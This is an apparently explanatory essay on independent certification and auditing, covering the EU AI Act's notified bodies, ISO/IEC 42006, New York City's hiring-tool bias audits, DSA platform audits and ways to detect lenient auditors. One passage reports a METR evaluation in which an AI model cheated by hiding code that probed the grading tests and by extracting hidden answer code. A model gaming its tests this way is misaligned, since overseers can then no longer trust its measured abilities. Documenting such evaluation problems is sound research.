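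The remaining certifiers couldn't keep up. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications for certificates under the new rules and issued 1,990. The old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, which could have taken safe devices off the market along with unsafe ones. So in 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

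So stricter oversight of certifiers kept many devices under the older, weaker rules for several more years. Some of the certifiers that left may have been bad, and the oversight was partly meant to remove those. But the EU set a deadline for manufacturers before it had enough qualified certifiers to serve them.

The shortage has probably made certifiers more independent. If an honest report drives a client away, a certifier with a long waiting list can replace that client at once, while the client has to join another queue. But the shortage has also made certifiers slow and expensive, and the added independence will disappear if enough new certifiers enter the market.

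It is hard to say how much safer the reforms made medical devices. The 2017 Regulation changed the requirements for devices and certifiers at the same time, so a simple comparison of accidents before and after couldn't separate the two effects.

### Certifiers under the AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and uses the same design for some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, called the provider, may first need a notified body to assess the system.

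*Article 31* of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither its senior managers nor its assessors may help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems. The body can't sell consultancy that might compromise its judgement. It must have enough permanent staff who understand the relevant AI systems and their data.

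The same article requires liability insurance. This protects victims if the certifier is too small to pay damages, but it weakens the deterrent because the insurer bears much of the loss. The insurer could restore some of the deterrent by charging careless certifiers higher premiums.

Article 31 sets no cooling-off period and no limit on how long a certifier may serve the same provider, which makes it weaker on both points than the American rules for accountants. It also allows the provider to pay its certifier.

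The text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya bans the authorities that approve notified bodies from selling certification or consultancy. It also bars the officials who assess a notified body from deciding whether to approve it.

The European Commission can step in if a national authority is too lenient. Under *Article 37* of the AI Act, it investigates when there is reason to doubt a notified body and can ask the member state to act. If the state doesn't, the Commission itself can withdraw the notified body's designation. But the AI Act doesn't provide for joint assessments like those for medical devices. Other countries' main chance to object comes after the national authority has decided.

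A certifier that loses its designation must tell its clients within 10 days, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*. The authority then has three months to report on how the loss affects certificates already issued. Planning for these effects makes the threat of withdrawing a designation more credible, though it would still be difficult to withdraw one from a certifier with a large market share.

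### Which AI systems need a certifier?

Most of the AI uses that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk don't need a certifier. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules for these uses, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the new dates and the revised rules for AI in regulated products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
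|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition and emotion recognition | The provider may assess itself if it fully applies the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

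A company that makes hiring software can therefore declare that its own system complies, and no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. The regulator can still investigate, and the Commission can later require notified bodies for more uses. The Commission enforces separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

When a biometric system does need a notified body, the provider can usually choose which one, as PIP could. But if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public regulator assesses it instead.

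The 2026 amendments also take the choice away from some large AI companies. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment the system needs. The same applies to systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and the Commission can end the arrangement immediately if the work is poor.

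This resembles outside appointment in Gujarat, except that the provider pays the notified body directly. That should be a fairly small weakness as long as the provider can't influence the fee or the next appointment. The arrangement's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. It excludes AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and most other high-risk systems don't need a notified body, so it will apply mainly to biometric systems.

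The Act also lets notified bodies examine the data used for training and testing, and run their own tests if the provider's aren't good enough. They can inspect the trained model only after other reasonable methods have failed. They must audit the provider periodically, but the Act doesn't require these audits to be unannounced.

A surprise visit to an office may not reveal much about software. PIP hid drums of silicone, whereas a dishonest AI provider could give the certifier a safer version of the program than the one it sells. The closest equivalent to an unannounced visit would be for the certifier to get the product as an ordinary customer and test that version.

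### The certifiers are late again

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by a year, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities.

Existing certifiers of regulated products may assess the AI in those products for now, if an authority has already checked that they meet the AI Act's main requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. To reduce paperwork, they can make a single application under both the AI Act and the product law, if the product law provides for one. A medical-device certifier might therefore get a joint assessment.

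Team-NB, the association of medical-device certifiers, doubts that the extra year is enough. It expects that authorities may be unable to start designating certifiers under the AI Act until early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half for authorities to designate the certifiers and for the certifiers to assess the products. Team-NB's members would benefit from lighter requirements, but experience with medical devices supports its warning.

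A provider of a biometric system can assess itself only if official standards exist and it applies them in full. If the standards are late, more providers will need a notified body while few are available. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the European standards organisations approved the first one, on quality management, in June 2026. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* describes the German company DEKRA as the first certifier accredited to audit biometric AI under the Act. An accredited certifier still needs the national authority's approval to become a notified body.

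The postponement also helps companies that sell their systems early. The high-risk rules generally won't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Providers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

### ISO/IEC 42006

Companies can also get AI certificates that no law requires. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks that an organisation uses to run its AI work. Certifiers soon began selling audits against the standard.

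In July 2025 ISO and its partner organisation, the IEC, published a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for certifiers. It adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). Accreditors can use both to decide whether a certifier is fit to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

The general standard already contains the main independence rules. A certifier can't sell advice on management systems, and anyone who has advised a client must wait two years before auditing that client. Someone outside the audit team must decide whether to grant the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 adds its own section on conflicts of interest.

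Much of the new standard concerns competence, according to the contents list published by ISO. It sets general and specialised technical requirements for staff, who must demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and it has rules for using outside auditors and technical experts. These rules address the problem that a good auditor of office procedures may know little about AI.

A compulsory annex on audit time and the examples of how to calculate it take up 14 of the 31 pages of ISO/IEC 42006. Audit time matters because an auditor can charge less by doing less work. In Gujarat, many auditors charged too little to have done all the measurements. If every certifier has to spend a minimum time on an audit, none can win clients by offering a much shorter one. Auditors could still waste the time, so an accreditor would have to check how they used it.

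BSI (2025), the British standards body, argues that the standard will protect customers from a "wild west" of unchecked auditors. It notes that hundreds of British firms sell AI assurance, and that many of them also develop AI. BSI has a commercial interest, since it sells the standard and certifies companies, including KPMG Australia, to ISO/IEC 42001. Its concern is still reasonable. Accreditation is voluntary, so an unaccredited firm can still sell its own certificates, and customers have to know to look for the accreditor's mark.

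Auditors assess the organisation's AI management system (IEC, 2025), so even a properly accredited certificate doesn't attest that a model is safe. Suppose a developer's procedure requires staff to test each new model for dangerous abilities and a senior manager to approve its release. The auditor can check that the test took place and that the manager signed. If the test found a serious danger and the manager accepted the risk by the proper procedure, the company might well keep its certificate.

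Customers may not notice that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't validate any particular tool. In a survey that BSI cites, 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. PIP also had a certified quality system, but patients could not tell from the certificate what was in their implants.

The certificate still has some value. A company that assigns responsibility for risks and keeps records of its tests is easier to audit and probably less likely to overlook a problem. Regulators may also give the certificate some credit, as California does in accepting certain earlier ISO audits. ISO says certifiers can use ISO/IEC 42006 in wider schemes for certifying AI products. Such a scheme would also need a standard for what the product must do and someone to test whether the product meets it.

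## New York City's hiring audits: a mandate without an overseer

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, requires an outside auditor to check hiring software for bias. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* (2024). Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company that makes hiring software can declare for itself that the software complies.

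The law covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as a program that ranks applicants, to pick people for jobs or promotions in the city. The employer can't use the tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. These duties fall on the employer and not on the vendor that built the tool, partly because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere.

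The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) records two drafts and two public hearings before the final version of April 2023, and enforcement began on 5 July. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day, so a single continuing breach could cost an employer up to $547,500 a year.

Local Law 144 doesn't require a hiring tool to pass its audit. Under that law, an employer can publish figures showing that its software heavily favours men and keep using it. Federal discrimination law still applies, and the published figures could help someone who sues.

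### Who counts as independent

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) summarises the city's definition of an independent auditor. The auditor can't have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, and can't have a contractual or financial interest in an organisation that uses, develops or distributes it. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest, since the employer hires the auditor.

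Nobody registers these auditors, inspects their finished work or disciplines them, and the fines are for employers. New York relies almost entirely on disclosure, one of the overseer's tools described at the start. One member of the public argued on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page that auditors should be regulated too, but the final rule created no body to regulate them.

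### The impact ratio

The law does prescribe a formula. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. Dividing that rate by the highest selection rate of any group gives the group's impact ratio.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 men and 30 women. The selection rates are 0.50 for men and 0.30 for women. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, and for men it is 1.

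For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. For both kinds of tool, the auditor must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law doesn't require ratios by age or disability.

American employers tend to judge these numbers by the "four-fifths rule", a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 does not mention the rule, but employers know that a ratio of 0.60 could lead to a lawsuit or a federal investigation.

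### Why so few audits appeared

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
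|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The missing audits don't prove that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may use one that the law doesn't cover, or may have posted its report where the students didn't find it. In any of these cases, the employer could be within the law or close to it. Other employers may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have bought an audit and kept it private. An outsider can't tell which explanation applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

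The law's definition of a tool creates much of the uncertainty. The software must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the department took to mean that the software's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules the rest. If an employer gives a program's score 40% of the weight in a decision and the interview 30%, the law applies, but another employer using the same program is exempt if it swaps those weights. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that decision. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

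*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 46 public comments on the last draft and found that industry wanted to keep the phrase "substantially assist", while civil society groups often wanted it removed.

An employer also has a financial reason not to publish a bad result. The fine for not publishing is capped and depends on somebody complaining, whereas a discrimination case can cost far more. That would help explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. They also considered that auditors might have measured wrongly, and doubted that the tools were simply that fair.

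For *Auditing the Audits*, a later and larger study, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits they found, in 44 reports by 11 auditors, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This less favorable result doesn't contradict the earlier count, because a single audit can report a dozen or more ratios and only one has to be low. Some auditors therefore did report unwelcome figures, and some employers published them. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex combined, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

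### What auditors said about the work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024 and found no agreement on what an auditor was. Some interviewees measured the tool and wrote the report. Others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on fixing problems, or certified that someone else's audit was sound. Many did more than one of these jobs.

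Several interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some sold advice alongside the audit and saw no conflict with the law's definition of independence, and two said the advice was more lucrative than the audit. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should give a verdict and no guidance. Two interviewees pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

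One interviewee defended working closely with clients on how they kept their data, saying it made a better audit possible. This is a reasonable argument and may well be true where a client's records are disorganized, but Andersen could have said the same about its work for Enron.

Some employers did early audits in-house, on the theory that another department of the same company was independent. But employees have a contractual and financial interest in their employer. A registration requirement would have caught this conflict of interest immediately.

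Auditors also struggled to get data. Employers were responsible for the audits, but vendors often held the records and had little reason to share them, and confidentiality agreements made access harder. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though they said they would never do this themselves.

### Opinion shopping among AI auditors

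Lam and colleagues describe tougher independence as "a business risk" for auditors in this market. Little or nothing stops an auditor from making its audits as easy as possible in order to win clients, and clients are free to look for the easiest audit. An auditor that adopts tougher independence rules than the city's, for example by refusing all consulting work, gives up income and may lose clients to one that meets only the legal minimum.

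If we apply the earlier worked example to New York, even a small risk of losing the client outweighs the expected penalty for a bad audit. The chance that anyone repeats the calculation is close to zero, and no authority can fine or strike off the auditor. A lawsuit might expose a bad audit, but the auditor faces almost no other risk from doing one.

Even though no tool has to pass its audit, clients have reason to shop around for an auditor, because they want a cheap, quick audit with impact ratios above 0.8. Most of the auditors Groves and colleagues spoke to said they had to deal with the four-fifths rule, which sets that threshold, to satisfy clients.

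Everyone who wrote the framework works for BABL AI, one of the three busiest auditors in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. They would benefit from rules that their cheaper competitors found hard to meet. They give no figures for clients lost, so their account is insider testimony that can't show how common opinion shopping is. But it fits the interviews, and in one respect it runs against their interest, because it casts doubt on the audits they sell.

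One auditor's reports stated whether each tool had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published report from that auditor in which a tool had failed. Some tools passed in audits where the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. This suggests that the auditor was lenient but doesn't prove it, because clients whose tools failed could have kept the reports to themselves.

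The remedy would be for the city to impose the tougher independence rules on every auditor, as with Manheim and colleagues' rule on confidentiality agreements.

### How the city enforced the law

The department relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know enough to file one. They may not know that software scored them, let alone whether the law covered that software. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints by the time they published, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by 2025.

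In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked companies' compliance. RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the department had found one.

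This was a kind of back-check on the regulator rather than the auditors. The 17 cases are only possible breaches, but a gap that wide suggests that the department had problems beyond a shortage of complaints, because it missed cases at companies it had reviewed.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, but it sells bias audits and stands to gain if they follow that advice.

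The city took a further but modest step in 2026 with Local Law 25, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the "significant enforcement gaps" from the Comptroller's audit in its advice to employers.

Better enforcement would mainly produce more audits. It wouldn't show whether the audits were accurate, because the department polices employers, not auditors. Gerchick and colleagues came closest to checking the auditors, but they had only the published reports and couldn't repeat the calculations on the applicants' records.

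### One formula, many kinds of audit

Every auditor in New York uses the same ratio, but the results for different employers' tools aren't comparable. The rules specify how to calculate the ratio but leave most of what goes into it to the auditor and the client. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists matters the rules leave open, including how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence it collects and how it interprets that evidence.

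About 75% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. The rules allow test data where there are too few real records, but they don't specify how to create it. One auditor used a random number function to generate scores for imaginary applicants, so ratios calculated from those scores contain no information about the tool.

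Real records have problems too. An auditor may pool data from many employers that use the same tool. Suppose the pool contains 100,000 applicants, of whom 500 applied to one employer. That employer's ratio could be 0.60 while the pooled ratio on its website was 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues found several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, whose audits of HireVue tools seemed to contain identical results. Pooling is legal and may explain this, but readers couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were reading. An auditor may also leave out particular periods if it says so.

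Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits were missing this information for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and another 100 applicants don't state their sex. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected every one, the true rate for women would be 50 out of 200, and the ratio would be 0.50. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the published figures and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is very unlikely, but 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8 when they assumed that the unknown applicants belonged to the groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

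Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that some auditors fill in missing data by guessing applicants' race and sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because women are half the population.

Even the choice of comparison group varied. The rule requires auditors to divide each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did. One source of confusion is which groups to include, since auditors are allowed to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The invented figures below show how much this can matter.

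| Group | Selection rate | Ratio if group C counts as the highest | Ratio if the auditor compares with group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| B | 40% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| C (1% of applicants) | 60% | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The tool and the applicants are the same in both versions, but Group B falls well short of four-fifths in one and just reaches it in the other.

For tools that give scores, the median may differ from the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 1. The employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men. The ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33, but the audit doesn't have to include it.

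Auditors also disagree about how much to examine. Lam and colleagues' method covers the ratios, who in the company is responsible for bias, and whether the company has assessed the risks. In their method, the company runs the calculations and the auditor checks the evidence, which they argue keeps the auditor from reviewing its own work. Another auditor might calculate the ratios itself and examine nothing else, and both can publish the result as a Local Law 144 bias audit.

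Automating the calculations doesn't remove these differences. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to produce these audits. They still list data requirements, the choice of demographic groups and data reliability among the problems that other cities should address.

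Groves and colleagues want standards for auditors and suggest that a body like the PCAOB oversee the auditors. Gerchick and colleagues concentrate on the reports, and recommend that a public agency keep them all in one place, in a standard format, with the tool's version number and the dates of the data. Readers often can't compare a tool's results from one year to the next. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to reuse the old data, and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

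## Uniform procedures and comparable results

New York gave every auditor the same formula, but readers still couldn't compare the results. Supporters of uniform audit procedures would standardize much more than the formula.

They argue that auditors should use the same scope (the systems and versions examined), tests, thresholds for failure and report format, because people use audit reports to compare companies. An employer buying hiring software, an insurer setting a premium and a regulator deciding where to look first all need to make such comparisons. If two auditors used different methods, a difference between their results may come from the auditors and not from the companies.

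The second step can be written as a sum. Let $Q$ be a company's true quality and $M$ the amount by which the auditor's method shifts the result. The difference between the reported results $R$ of companies A and B is then

$$R_A - R_B = (Q_A - Q_B) + (M_A - M_B)$$

If the method shifts both results equally, the last bracket is zero and only the real difference remains. This holds even if the method is biased. A scale that reads two kilos too high still shows which of two people weighs more, provided they both use it.

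Lam and colleagues want auditors to work from public, standardised criteria. They add that a narrow and precise scope would let people compare the performance of audits. Auditors also have reason to want standard practices, because they may otherwise be held liable for giving false assurance.

### Three scores for one AI model

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with three very different scores (METR, 2026). The differences show how much one scoring rule can affect a result.

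METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave GPT-5.6 more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

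METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

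| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR warns that none of these figures is a robust measurement of what Sol can do. The highest is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. The middle one has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR still believes that Sol's software and research abilities aren't significantly beyond those of the best existing models, but it bases this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend.

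The highest score is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer, Sol's score of 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If a second evaluator had tested Sol and counted cheating as success, its readers would have thought Sol was far ahead of both.

A shared scoring rule would prevent that, but it wouldn't be enough. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators would have to share those too. Even under METR's usual rule, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so a rival model that scored 15 hours might be no better than Sol.

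A single rule also may not suit every reader. An employer who wants work done properly should count cheating as failure. The same rule might mislead a regulator worried about a model's capabilities, because a model that cheated on a task could perhaps have solved it honestly. The sensible compromise is to use one rule for the headline figure and publish the figures under the other rules beside it, as METR did.

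OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but cautions the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Two auditors and one duty under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. The audits cover AI indirectly, since many of these services use recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees.

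In its draft of the audit rules, the European Commission wanted the reports to offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny". It also wanted auditors to adapt their methods to each service. These aims conflict, as the first two rounds of audits show.

The social network X is a good test because it changed auditors between the rounds. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require a platform to assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, such as risks to public health or elections. X's auditor in 2024, FTI Consulting, gave negative conclusions on parts of both articles. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes basic gaps that FTI found in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired another firm, BDO, for 2025.

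In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO says it reached no conclusion on the same duties because the Commission was investigating X and BDO hadn't seen enough of the material behind the investigation. But FTI had faced the same situation, since the Commission had opened its proceedings in December 2023, and had still given its view.

The two auditors didn't follow the same standards either. FTI's audit of X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), relies on standards for auditing information systems and on FTI's own definition of "reasonable" assurance. BDO used a general international standard for assurance work, and it acknowledges that different but acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results.

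X's latest audit therefore didn't include the earlier negative findings, even though no auditor had found that X had fixed the problems. Albert thinks X chose an auditor that it could expect to withhold judgement. The sequence looks like opinion shopping, but X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and the DSA doesn't require a platform to keep the same one.

Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that, in the first round, EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook and KPMG skipped six for TikTok, on the same grounds as BDO. He finds nothing in the DSA that allows this, and argues that auditors should examine a duty more closely when it is under investigation.

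### The same label for different results

Even the overall grades aren't comparable. The rules allow an overall grade of positive, positive with comments, or negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 2025 reports on 23 services. BDO gave X an overall negative because it couldn't judge some duties. Under the rules BDO quotes, that grade requires a negative conclusion on at least one duty, and BDO had reached none. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram also couldn't judge some duties, but it gave no overall grade.

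Readers would learn little from the overall grade even if auditors applied it consistently. One negative conclusion makes the whole audit negative, so a platform that breaks one rule gets the same grade as one that breaks twenty. Of the 23 services, 19 got a negative grade.

KPMG also counted conclusions on individual duties and found that the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6% in a year, which it describes as steady improvement. Some of the fall may reflect improvement, but four of the services were new to the audits, and the count no longer included FTI's negative findings on X's risk assessment. KPMG itself audits platforms, so it has some interest in showing that the system works.

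Report format can distort such counts too. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025, after having none the year before. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty in the article. If a platform breaks one of six duties in an article, an auditor who reports by duty produces one negative and five positives, while an auditor who reports by article could produce six negatives in KPMG's count.

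### Each platform's own yardstick

In *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Chapman (2025) compared how auditors checked two articles on recommender systems, which, among other things, require platforms to let users change what the system shows them. For YouTube, the auditor appears to have compared the system's output before and after a user changed the settings, while for Facebook it appears to have relied mainly on documents and sample changes. EY audited both platforms, so hiring the same firm doesn't guarantee the same test.

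The option to change the settings must be "directly and easily accessible". Pinterest's definition of this included access with one click, while Snap's required only that tools be available to all users. In many cases the auditors adopted the platforms' definitions. Under its agreement with Meta, EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law, according to Holznagel.

Facebook, for instance, defined a "timely" response to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. If another platform chose 24 hours and usually answered in 30, it would fail its audit because of its stricter standard, while Facebook could take twice as long and pass.

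KPMG (2025) found that the first round of audit reports generally had a consistent structure, with a description of the procedures and a conclusion for each article. But Zornetta (2026) examined the reports on nineteen platforms and search engines in *Beyond Self-Reporting* and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. A common format helps readers find the conclusion on a given duty, but they also need to know that different auditors mean the same thing when they state the same conclusion.

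### Do companies with the same auditor have more comparable accounts?

Company accounts give some evidence on whether written standards are enough to make audit results comparable. American companies have followed detailed common rules for decades, and their auditors follow common auditing standards. If they were enough, it shouldn't matter which large firm audits a company.

Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe (2014), in *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability*, paired American companies in the same industry and year, from 1987 to 2011, and compared their accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that hasn't arrived or left as cash, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for yet. They often depend on estimates, so the auditor has room to influence them. Two companies with the same Big 4 auditor had more similar accruals than two with different Big 4 auditors, and their earnings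 also moved together more closely over time.

The average effect on accruals was only about 0.1% of a company's total assets. It was nearer 0.4% in a stronger test, which used companies that changed auditors. The median company's operating profit was 7.33% of its assets, so a shift of 0.4% of assets would change that profit by about 5.5%. An investor comparing two companies would want to know about a difference of that size.

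Similar companies might choose the same auditor, for example because it specialises in their industry. But the result held when Francis and colleagues removed pairs with a specialist auditor. Together with the results for companies that switched auditors, this makes it likely that the auditors caused at least part of the similarity.

Francis and colleagues' explanation is that each large firm has its own manual for applying the official standards. They cite a study of companies that published warnings about the reliability of certain figures they had to disclose. EY's clients were four times as likely to do this as clients of other national firms. EY's guidance included such a warning as an example, and its clients copied it almost word for word.

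For smaller audit firms, the evidence that sharing an auditor made accounts more comparable was weak and inconsistent. Francis and colleagues had expected this, since a small firm is less able to pay for a detailed manual. Most AI auditors are small, so they are unlikely to become consistent without outside help. The result also suggests that auditors given only principles will write their own rules, which will differ from firm to firm.

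But similar accounts aren't necessarily better. As Francis and colleagues note, the American accounting standard-setter distinguishes comparability from uniformity. Comparable reports make similar companies look similar and different companies look different. An auditor that approved everything would give uniform but worthless results.

### How uniform audits expose soft auditors

Uniform procedures make it easier to spot an auditor whose findings differ from those of the others. If all auditors use the same tests and the same definition of a serious fault, an overseer can compare how often each auditor finds one.

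Suppose 40% of audits normally find a serious fault. An auditor that does 20 audits should then find one in about eight of them. If it finds one in only two audits or fewer, it might just have been lucky in its clients. The probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{20}{k}(0.4)^k(0.6)^{20-k} \approx 0.0036$$

or about 0.36%. An overseer that watches ten such auditors has more chances to be fooled. The probability that at least one of ten honest auditors gets such a low count by luck is $1-(1-0.0036)^{10}$, or about 3.6%. The result justifies an inspection, though not a punishment on its own.

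However, this rule misses most soft auditors. Suppose that when an auditor finds a serious fault, it leaves the fault out of its report half the time, so that only 20% of its reports mention one. The table shows how often different rules would flag this auditor.

| An auditor is flagged if it reports a serious fault in | Chance of flagging one honest auditor | Chance of flagging at least one of ten honest auditors | Chance of flagging the soft auditor |
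|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer of 20 audits | 0.36% | 3.6% | 21% |
| 4 or fewer of 20 audits | 5.1% | 41% | 63% |
| 26 or fewer of 100 audits | 0.24% | 2.4% | 94% |

With 20 audits from each auditor, the overseer must either miss most soft auditors of this kind or suspect many honest ones. It needs about 100 to avoid both.

The auditors must also have similar clients. If an honest auditor specialises in careful companies, of which only 15% have a serious fault, it has a 40% chance of finding serious faults in two or fewer of 20 audits. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would give each auditor a similar mix of clients. Without random assignment, the overseer could adjust for the size and type of client, but companies that choose a lenient auditor may have more to hide than their size and type would suggest.

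The test only finds auditors that are more lenient than the rest. If they are all equally lenient, the normal rate is too low and none of them stands out. Reynolds and Francis's comparison of large and small clients has the same weakness, but back-checks do not.

Hiring software might eventually provide enough audits. The New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected average between ten and eleven per auditor. There are far fewer leading AI developers to audit. If five of them each had two audits a year and two auditors shared the work equally, each auditor would need four years to reach 20 audits and 20 years to reach 100. The models, and probably the tests, would have changed several times by then.

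For leading developers, an overseer would do better to have two auditors independently examine the same version of the same model. Differences between clients then can't explain a disagreement between the auditors, and the overseer can learn something from even one pair of reports. X's two audits don't allow this comparison because they covered different years.

### Training for the test

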